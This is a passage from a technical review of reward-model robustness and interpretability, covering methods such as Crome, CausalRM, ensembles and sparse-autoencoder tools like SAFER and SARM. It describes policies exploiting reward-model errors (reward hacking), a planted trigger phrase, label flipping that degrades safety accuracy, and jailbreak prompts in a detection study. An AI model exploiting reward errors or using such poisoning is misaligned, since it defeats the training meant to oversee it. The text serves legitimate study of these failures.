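If spurious features are the problem, training pairs that break the link between those features and quality should help. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses a larger language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to make such pairs. Gemini names the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The original and the rewrite form a new pair with a known ranking.

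Pairs that differ only in a spurious feature are harder to make. Nobody has a full list of such features, and a rewrite that changes the style can easily change the content too. Crome instead attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them as tied. Neither answers the question, so a reward model that prefers the longer one is making a mistake. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

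loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) over ranked pairs − ½ Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over tied pairs.

A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the gap is zero and 1.13 when it is 2 in either direction.

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of an explicit reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy on safety improved most, from 69.3% to 84.1%, while accuracy on easy chat fell by one percentage point. On hard chat, Crome reached 65.8%, below the 69.2% reached by RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method.

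The results on reWordBench are better evidence about spurious features, because Crome's training pairs included none of that benchmark's transformations. Models that compare two responses directly did better with Crome than with RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations. The Crome models still lost about 20% of their RewardBench accuracy on the transformed inputs, compared with 21.5% for the RRM models. Reliance on spurious features was therefore part of the problem, but most of the fragility remained.

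Crome trained without the tied pairs had the lowest accuracy of any version on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Training a reward model to respond to quality evidently doesn't make it insensitive to everything else. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one worked best on reWordBench.

Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge and have little to do with spurious features. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B to write the pairs, Crome still raised average accuracy on reWordBench from 60.0% to 67.9%. But even Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model trained with its pairs.

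They also suggest that Crome protects against rare spurious features, which are more likely to appear when N is large. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice of response to the ordinary model's in 28.1% of cases at N = 4 and 44.8% at N = 32. It preferred the ordinary model's choice in 13.9% and 21.9% of cases, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of cases at both values of N. Its lead probably widened only because the two models chose different responses more often, so these figures give no sign of special protection against rare features.

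### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate spurious features inside the network. This is a different team from the one behind GRM, and its method is called CausalRM. An encoder turns the hidden representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and a linear layer computes the score from the causal part alone. The encoder minimises

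L_preference + λ₁ KL_causal + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ KL_non-causal − λ₄ L_adversary.

The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and the reconstruction term makes the parts together retain the information in the original representation. L_adversary is the preference loss of a second scoring layer that receives only the non-causal part. This layer is trained to predict preferences well, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions worse, so the non-causal part should end up with no information about preferences.

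CausalRM raised average accuracy on unfamiliar maths datasets from 83.0% to 85.6%, and on unfamiliar dialogue from 59.7% to 62.3%. Accuracy on familiar data rose by 2.2 points for maths and 1.7 for dialogue, so most of the improvement was not specific to distribution shift. The unfamiliar maths was easier to judge than the familiar maths, on which the standard model scored 67.9%.

The result was more dramatic when the researchers planted a clue in the training data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both at test time. On the familiar dialogue sets, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

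It isn't clear why CausalRM did so well. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted the labels very well. Nothing in the loss marks it as spurious. The adversary removes predictive information from the non-causal part, which should push the phrase into the part that determines the score. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, lost only 4.0 points, so much of CausalRM's protection may come from limiting information.

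Results after reinforcement learning are hard to attribute to the split too:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, unfamiliar maths | Policy's accuracy on the same datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The policy started at 80.0%. GoalRM, which shapes the representation with a contrastive loss and has no causal split, did almost as well as CausalRM. InfoRM ranked responses about as accurately as GoalRM but severely degraded the policy, so its robustness to the planted phrase didn't carry over to optimisation.

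### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If the models make different errors on responses far from their training data, those errors should partly cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models. Training on comparisons doesn't fix a zero point for each model's scores, so the researchers had to make the scores comparable across models. They did this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair.

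Best-of-N summaries chosen using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and to 90% with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, so greater diversity more than doubled the gain over a single model. *UMM-RM* cites a similar finding that ensembles resist exploitation better when their members differ inside the network than when they differ only in the final layer.

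Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that the members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Three of the five members produced this effect on their own, which was enough to affect the ensemble's average. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

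These shared errors have more than one source. Preferred summaries were slightly longer in the data, so the growth in length exaggerates a real pattern. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the members probably favoured them because of something else they shared, such as their architecture or the source of their pretraining text. Models with different pretraining seeds see different samples of text from the same source.

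Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, this variance is 0.6σ², equivalent to averaging fewer than two independent models. Infinitely many members would reduce it only to 0.5σ². If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the response picked from K candidates exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance above, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the limit is 3.7 points for one model, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for infinitely many.

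Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists were one point better and the members had judged them correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality. An outside judge also makes mistakes, and random noise in its scores looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two judges with independent errors can correct for this.

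The GRM experiments included an ensemble of three models that differed only in their random seeds. With 400,000 training pairs, the ensemble scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment, above the single fine-tuned model and below GRM. The single model's errors were therefore partly due to chance, but GRM also seems to have corrected some errors that averaging did not.

### Choosing between different goals

Ensemble members differ by chance, whereas Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) deliberately looked for reward functions that fit the same training data but give different rewards in other situations. They did this in CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explained the training rewards equally well.

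Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 new ones in which the coin could be anywhere. It saved images from the first 50 steps of each and received no reward. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which matched the two goals. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

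| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

This is good evidence for underspecification. One human choice between two options was enough to redirect the agent, so the network could represent the right goal, but the training data did not single it out. Averaging the candidates also helped without any human input, probably because they differed in the relevant way.

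The size of the effect is less certain. The standard agent didn't get the 100,000 steps of extra practice in the new levels, although that is tiny next to the 200 million steps in its original training. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't say how many of those misses were due to lack of skill. Their algorithm is proprietary, so others can't check how it finds its candidates.

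CoinRun is also an unusually easy case because there were only two plausible goals. A reward model for text can differ from human judgement in far more ways. In principle, ten well-chosen questions could pick out one of 1,000 candidates, but questions help only if one of the candidates is correct.

### Writing criteria before scoring

A reward model might also fail on a new kind of task because it doesn't apply the right concept of quality. Some newer models therefore write out criteria or reasons before scoring a response. In *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a language model lists criteria for the particular prompt, scores the response on each, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. In the paper's example, an ordinary reward model might favour bullet points in an essay on Napoleon, where a suitable criterion would be depth of analysis.

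CARMO improved on the best earlier result for untrained judges on RewardBench by 2.1%. Its theory is less persuasive. One theorem shows that for any fixed list of criteria, some true reward exists that no weighted sum of them can predict, but a list written for one prompt can also leave out criteria that matter. Another theorem shows that CARMO has a lower error than a model with some spurious criteria, but it assumes that every criterion CARMO uses is relevant.

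Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing between them. They began with three specialist models, for maths, code and safety. A single student model then wrote its own critiques, and the relevant specialist supplied feedback on every token:

signal = log(specialist's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token).

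Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning on a mixture of all three domains, rewards only the final verdict, so a sloppy critique that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a careful one.

The specialists could also see written criteria that the student could not. This raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points, with the largest gain in safety. It also lengthened the critiques from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so the improvement may come from longer reasoning as well as better concepts.

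On tasks outside the three domains, the results depended on the kind of test:

| Test | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| Creative writing, best-of-N | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Professional writing, best-of-N | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Creative writing, pairs | 67.7% | 65.0% |

RM-OPD gained on one creative writing test and lost on the other, so a missing concept of good writing can't explain both results. Both models also write critiques, so the comparison is between training methods and doesn't show whether writing them helps.

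In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained a critique-writing model on maths alone. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.8% to 91.6% on code but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. Practice at checking maths solutions carried over to code but didn't teach the model to recognise harmful requests, so reasoning seems to help on new tasks mainly when they call for similar judgements.

The clearest test of a missing concept comes from robotics. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a language model compared movements that a person preferred with ones they did not, then described the person's intent. If the person had packed a paintbrush, the intent might be "pack art supplies". When the robot encountered an unseen object, such as modelling clay, the language model assessed whether it served the same intent. If it did, the system replaced the clay with the paintbrush in its description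 of the scene and applied the old reward function without retraining.

In simulations with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT beat the next best method at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer, by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without giving it the intent. The last comparison shows that the inferred intent itself helped. But the system received clean descriptions of every object, and Amin and colleagues warn that the language model can describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly.

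### New labels for the current policy

If the training data are out of date, developers can collect more as the policy changes. They sample responses from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model, and repeat. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, exploits lasted only when the reward model was frozen. The game and the type of reward model were the same with and without retraining, so the missing labels were probably an important part of the problem.

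The earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in a thousand shows why new labels can be so efficient. A comparison reveals the error only if exactly one of its two responses is overrated. Among 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, that happens about 20 times. Best-of-1,000 returns an overrated response 63% of the time, so about 43 pairs of its outputs would give as many useful comparisons.

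Once the reward model overrates all of the current policy's responses, comparing them only with each other stops working, because no pair shows how they compare with ordinary responses. Pairing each new response with one from the starting policy avoids this problem and also connects the new scores to the old ones.

New labels can also make a reward model worse at ranking responses from other sources. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training only on the policy's own responses made a reward model better at ranking those but worse at ranking other models' responses. In Atari, a program supplied cheap labels that were always correct. Human labels cost more, and if people prefer flattering answers, collecting more of their labels will not stop the reward model from scoring those answers too highly.

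### Where the extra information comes from

Crome, Armstrong's agent, GIFT and relabelling all add information that the original comparisons lacked, from either a person or a larger model. Their success is the best evidence in this report that underspecification causes many OOD failures, because small additions corrected networks that were already capable of learning the right rule. The quality of the added information limits the correction. If the language model that writes Crome's pairs treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the reward model will learn to do the same.

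GRM, CausalRM and ensembles use only the original comparisons. GRM and CausalRM change which of the functions that fit those comparisons is learned, while ensembles average several of them. GRM's gains on HHH-Alignment show that the choice of function can matter a great deal, though the reason is uncertain. None of these methods can learn a preference that the data don't reflect, and an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

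Many of the most striking gains came on shifts that the methods were built to handle. Armstrong and colleagues tested one game with two known goals. CausalRM's largest advantage was on a phrase that its designers had planted. GIFT's harder tests included objects chosen to mislead methods that rely on appearance or wording. Crome's results on reWordBench are stronger evidence because another team devised the changes, and Crome showed a modest improvement there.

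## What inspecting reward models has found

Choosing examples that correct a reward model requires knowing which wrong rule it learned. Inspecting the model might reveal that rule before an accuracy test does. Some inspection methods have found shortcuts that nobody had suspected, while others have mostly named behaviour that people already expected.

### Saliency maps and edited images

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained small networks to predict the reward in simple games. They then made saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each part of an image. For tiny images, they used the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. For Atari games, they blurred one region at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

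In the simplest game, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which is in one of two corners. The network receives images of the grid before and after each move. It should need the first image to tell whether the agent has reached the goal, because the agent covers the goal on arrival. The saliency map showed that the network's output depended little on that image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise, and they confirmed this with images made by hand. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had not reached one, and close to 0 when they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them.

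Inspecting the reward model therefore exposed a spurious feature before the model was tested under distribution shift. Measuring accuracy on familiar levels would not have revealed it, because relying on that feature gives nearly the right reward there.

The shortcut did little harm on levels with two goals. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative rewards for everything else. Reaching a goal was still the best outcome, so policies trained on these wrong values did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the level contained an object that erased the goals, the agent would learn to seek out that object and would get no true reward.

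In the saliency maps for the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display, which changes when the reward arrives. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help predict the reward, and the network relied mainly on the ball. Consistent with the maps, hiding the score made the reward predictions much noisier in Seaquest and left them unchanged in Breakout. Yet with the score hidden, a policy trained on the learned reward did relatively worse in Breakout, earning 35% as many points as one trained on the true reward, compared with 58% in Seaquest.

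A saliency map treats every change in a reward model's output as equally important, but a policy is affected only by changes in which behaviour earns the most reward. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already concluded from studying game-playing agents that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Michaud and colleagues used the maps to form hypotheses, which they then tested.

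### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Blurring has no obvious equivalent for text. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, instead used GPT-4o to rewrite responses. Given a pair of responses that the reward model has already ranked, GPT-4o picks out the words in one response that bear on one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity. It then rewrites the response around those words, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. A rewrite that flips the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. The share of pairs that flip measures how sensitive the model is to that attribute.

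Inspecting reward models can reveal differences that an accuracy test misses. In one comparison, two small models with the same architecture but different training data both correctly preferred a response that declined to identify the owner of a phone number over one that tried to help. The first model's preference flipped when the refusal became less polite, less assertive or less informative, among other changes. The second model's preference flipped for only two of the attributes, one of which was the handling of private information. Because its preference depended on fewer unrelated attributes, the second model seems more likely to choose correctly on other requests about private data. It was the only one of the three models tested that had been trained on harmlessness data, so the method recovered a difference that the researchers could check.

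It also found a flaw that nobody had specified. When GPT-4o rewrote a polite refusal to make it less appropriate, it added the phrase "the hell", and two reward models scored the new version higher. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 responses like "What do you mean?" and paired each with a version containing the phrase. The five models tested preferred the rude version in 75%, 56%, 51%, 30% and 15% of cases. The 15% was for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Wu and colleagues later tested with misleading code comments.

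Only the 75% figure clearly shows a preference for the phrase. With 110 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the next two models may have had no preference about rudeness either way. Still, the method revealed this weakness before anyone had set out to test for it. The discovery was partly luck, because the researchers chose the attribute but GPT-4o happened to produce the phrase. A rewrite may also change more than the intended attribute, which makes the flip rates less precise than they look.

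### Scoring every possible word

A search doesn't require choosing attributes if the responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

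Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma model's top answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama model.

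A low score for one word means little by itself, since most words are bad answers to this question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with 1.8 million choices that people had made on a website between pairs of things, people and concepts. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but they ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe responses. If so, these words are spurious features, because they are correlated with bad responses but don't make them bad. Poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to confirm.

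Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones in the search. After adjustment for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was significant in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, in five when it was about the greatest and in two when it was about the best. This resembles the preference for predictable text that Clymer and colleagues found, and it too suggests that some of the language model's tendencies remain after reward training.

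For longer answers, the researchers used gradients to propose token swaps that would raise the score. For the Gemma model, the best answers of two or three tokens were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with Markdown asterisks, which scored above 9. The best single token, "LOVE" without asterisks, scored 4.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference would mean about 99% of people prefer the version with asterisks.

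The token search doesn't require researchers to guess which words matter, and it revealed several biases that standard benchmarks had not. But one-word answers are unlike most of the responses reward models are trained on, so the search partly tests the models under distribution shift. Christian and colleagues caution that they don't know how these scores affect a policy during training, when a KL penalty constrains its outputs.

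### Preferences inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" turned out to be systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on 27 positively worded prompts, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "capability") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Gemma did. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

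To check the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. After the same number of comparisons, models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both.

Identical comparisons produced different preferences depending on the starting model, which is good evidence of underspecification. Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a mistake, so this is not a spurious feature in the usual sense. The result also suggests a drawback of one remedy, GRM, which protects pretrained features. Reward models trained with GRM still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues think GRM may preserve the base model's biases along with its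 useful features, but they haven't tested this separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The methods so far change the input and measure how the score changes. A sparse autoencoder is instead used to find the features inside the network that produce the score. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has activations, so each activation helps represent many features. The autoencoder is meant to separate these features.

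1. Run many texts through the network and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a vector x with d numbers.
2. Multiply x by a matrix to get M feature strengths, where M is much larger than d. Keep the K largest and set the rest to zero:

   z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).

3. Try to rebuild the original activations from the few features that remain:

   x̂ = W_dec z + b.

4. Adjust both matrices and the offset b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.
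5. Collect the texts on which each feature is strongest, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

If d is 2,048, M is 16,384 and K is 64, each vector must be rebuilt from 64 of the 16,384 features. Training works best when each feature represents something present in only a minority of texts, and people can often name such things. However, the loss does not require features to be nameable, and people name them only after training.

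The rebuilt activations are also never perfect. If a linear layer with weights u computes the score, then

u·x = u·x̂ + u·(x − x̂),

and the last term is a part of the score that no feature explains. It could be important even if the overall error is small. *IR³* (2026), which breaks a reconstructed reward function into a "scorecard" of features, adds a term to the training loss to reduce the error in the direction of u.

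### Finding safety features and altering the data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder of exactly this size to reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety. They wanted features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. If h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total strength over all preferred and all rejected responses, its contrast score is

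s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With h⁺ = 300, h⁻ = 100 and C = 100, for example, s is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

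The researchers then scored every training pair. A pair scored higher the more its preferred response activated the "safe" features, and the less it activated the "unsafe" ones, compared with the rejected response. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removed the lowest-scoring ones, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

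| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by reward scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5% flipped, chosen by SAFER | 83.1% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by SAFER | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |
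| 4% removed, chosen by SAFER | 94.2% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 90.9% |

Flipping about 500 labels chosen using the features lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 9 points and barely changed its chat accuracy, so the features must carry information about which pairs the model learns safety from. Choosing pairs by GPT-4o-mini's ratings instead barely affected safety, even when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels. The improvement from removing pairs is less convincing because it was less than 2 points, and flipping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points.

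Shi and colleagues took a feature associated with refusing harmful requests and amplified it fivefold while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

The features' names are less reliable than their effects. GPT-4o and a human reader both judged that one feature in the "unsafe" group responds to text about avoiding violence and showing respect. This feature may detect needless refusals, since in one example the rejected response declines to give tips for a video game.

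SAFER did not find a spurious feature, and its design makes finding one unlikely. Its GPT-4o rating step deliberately discards features that separate preferred from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety, which are the features anyone looking for shortcuts would want to examine.

A large contrast score also needs checking. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward pieces of reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by the form of the completion rather than the quality of the reasoning.

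### A reward built from named features

SAFER examines a reward model that already exists. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the autoencoder part of the reward model, in a design called SARM. They first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model, using ordinary text. They then discard the later layers and the autoencoder's decoder, freeze its encoder, and add a linear layer that turns the feature strengths into a score:

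r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M.

The weights w and the remaining language-model layers are trained on comparisons using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The model computes its score only from features with a nonzero strength, so the breakdown by feature accounts for the whole score.

Suppose a user asks how to hide evidence of hacking. Response A refuses and explains why, while Response B gives technical instructions. This example uses three of SARM's features with their published weights, but the feature strengths are invented.

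| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Adds to A | Strength in B | Adds to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | +0.80 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 2,000 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 500 | −0.44 | 2,000 | −1.75 |
| **Score** | | | **0.97** | | **−0.95** |

The difference is 1.93 points, so the model predicts that people prefer A 87% of the time. The table also shows that B received 0.80 points for being technical, although that is not a merit in a guide to hiding a crime. A real score from the largest SARM model is harder to interpret because up to 192 features can contribute to it.

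That model has about 4 billion parameters and scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Malik and colleagues found to predict performance in selection better than performance in training. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 71.8%, so interpretability seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%. They didn't report a score for an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer, so it isn't clear whether the sparse features themselves improve accuracy.

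Developers can also edit SARM by changing a weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety. This raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and left the scores of all other responses largely unchanged.

SARM's breakdown of the reward is exact, but GPT-4o generated the feature names from a handful of examples, so they may be wrong. One of the texts that activates the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The feature has a positive weight, and SARM uses feature activations only at the last token of the response, so ending with such a line might raise the score whatever came before it. Zhang and colleagues list the text as evidence of an ethical feature and don't report testing whether the feature responds to the closing line instead. SARM therefore describes what the reward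 model rewards, but it hasn't shown whether this feature is spurious, which inspection should reveal.

Later tools have mostly started from known biases. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features when the reward model scores new text. It needs no retraining, but someone must first suspect that formatting is a problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) criticises existing methods for editing reward models for applying a fixed correction to a bias that somebody has specified in advance.

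## Whether explanations hold on unseen inputs

Researchers usually inspect a reward model on text like its training data, but they want to know how it will score text that is unlike those data. The case for inspecting it anyway runs as follows:

1. If two functions agree on all the available data, accuracy on those data cannot tell them apart.
2. The two functions may still compute their scores differently.
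3. Inspecting the networks can show that difference.
4. Inspection can therefore warn of failures that no held-out test reveals.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a plan in which people judge an agent's behaviour, as in ordinary reward modelling, and also use transparency tools to give feedback on the reward model's internal workings. The agent learns to halt when it meets a situation too far from its training distribution. Hubinger thought it plausible that similar checks on agents would catch a model that had learned a proxy for the right goal, but unlikely that they would catch one actively trying to trick its inspectors.

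The claim about accuracy is true by definition. The claim about computation is almost as certain, since two functions that disagree on even one input must differ somewhere in how they compute their outputs. The argument therefore depends on whether people can detect the relevant difference from familiar inputs.

### Predicting a rule from the inside

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether explanations hold on unseen inputs using 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each network classified strings of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tried strings such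 as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. The networks fell into distinct groups, mainly those that counted and those that checked the nesting.

The researchers predicted each network's group from familiar strings alone by examining its attention heads, which determine how much the network draws on each symbol. Some heads picked out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which matters for nesting but not for counting. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns improved the predictions even when the researchers already knew each network's size and training settings.

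This is good evidence that inspection can reveal what held-out accuracy does not. But the heads did not always do what their patterns suggested. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, while networks with another type got better at it. The second type therefore interfered with the rule, even though its presence was a reliable sign of it. On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on those strings would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.

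A few networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, where it would have given only 75% accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks suppressed it only on familiar strings. Someone studying such a network only on familiar strings could easily miss the rule.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) successfully used the internal values of larger language models to predict whether the models' answers to unfamiliar prompts were right. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where a model stores the intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. The researchers take these stored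 values from an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira signs in place of dollar signs, and copy them into the model while it processes familiar prompts that it answers correctly. If the model then gives the answer it gave to the unfamiliar prompt, it probably solved that prompt in the usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is right. On unfamiliar prompts, this improved the average quality of the predictions by about 14% over earlier methods.

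Both teams had help that someone inspecting a reward model would lack. Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules and had hundreds of networks to compare, while Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that other researchers had already worked out. Human preference is much harder to break down into steps than a price comparison.

### Features that work only on familiar text

Explanations are also fitted to data. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from one collection of text, and a person or a language model then names each feature based on a few examples, as GPT-4o did for SARM.

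Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms". On English sentences, it identified the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description fit the examples it was based on but not the concept in general. Other descriptions were wrong from the start. For example, a feature that detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

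The same researchers tested whether spurious features explained why classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did badly under distribution shift. Removing the features that a language model considered least relevant raised AUC by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the remaining features must also have generalised poorly.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could be used to detect harmful intent in prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They had expected the method to work. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts were requests to count the words in a harmful text. The test set used different jailbreaks, harmless requests and source datasets from those in the training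 set.

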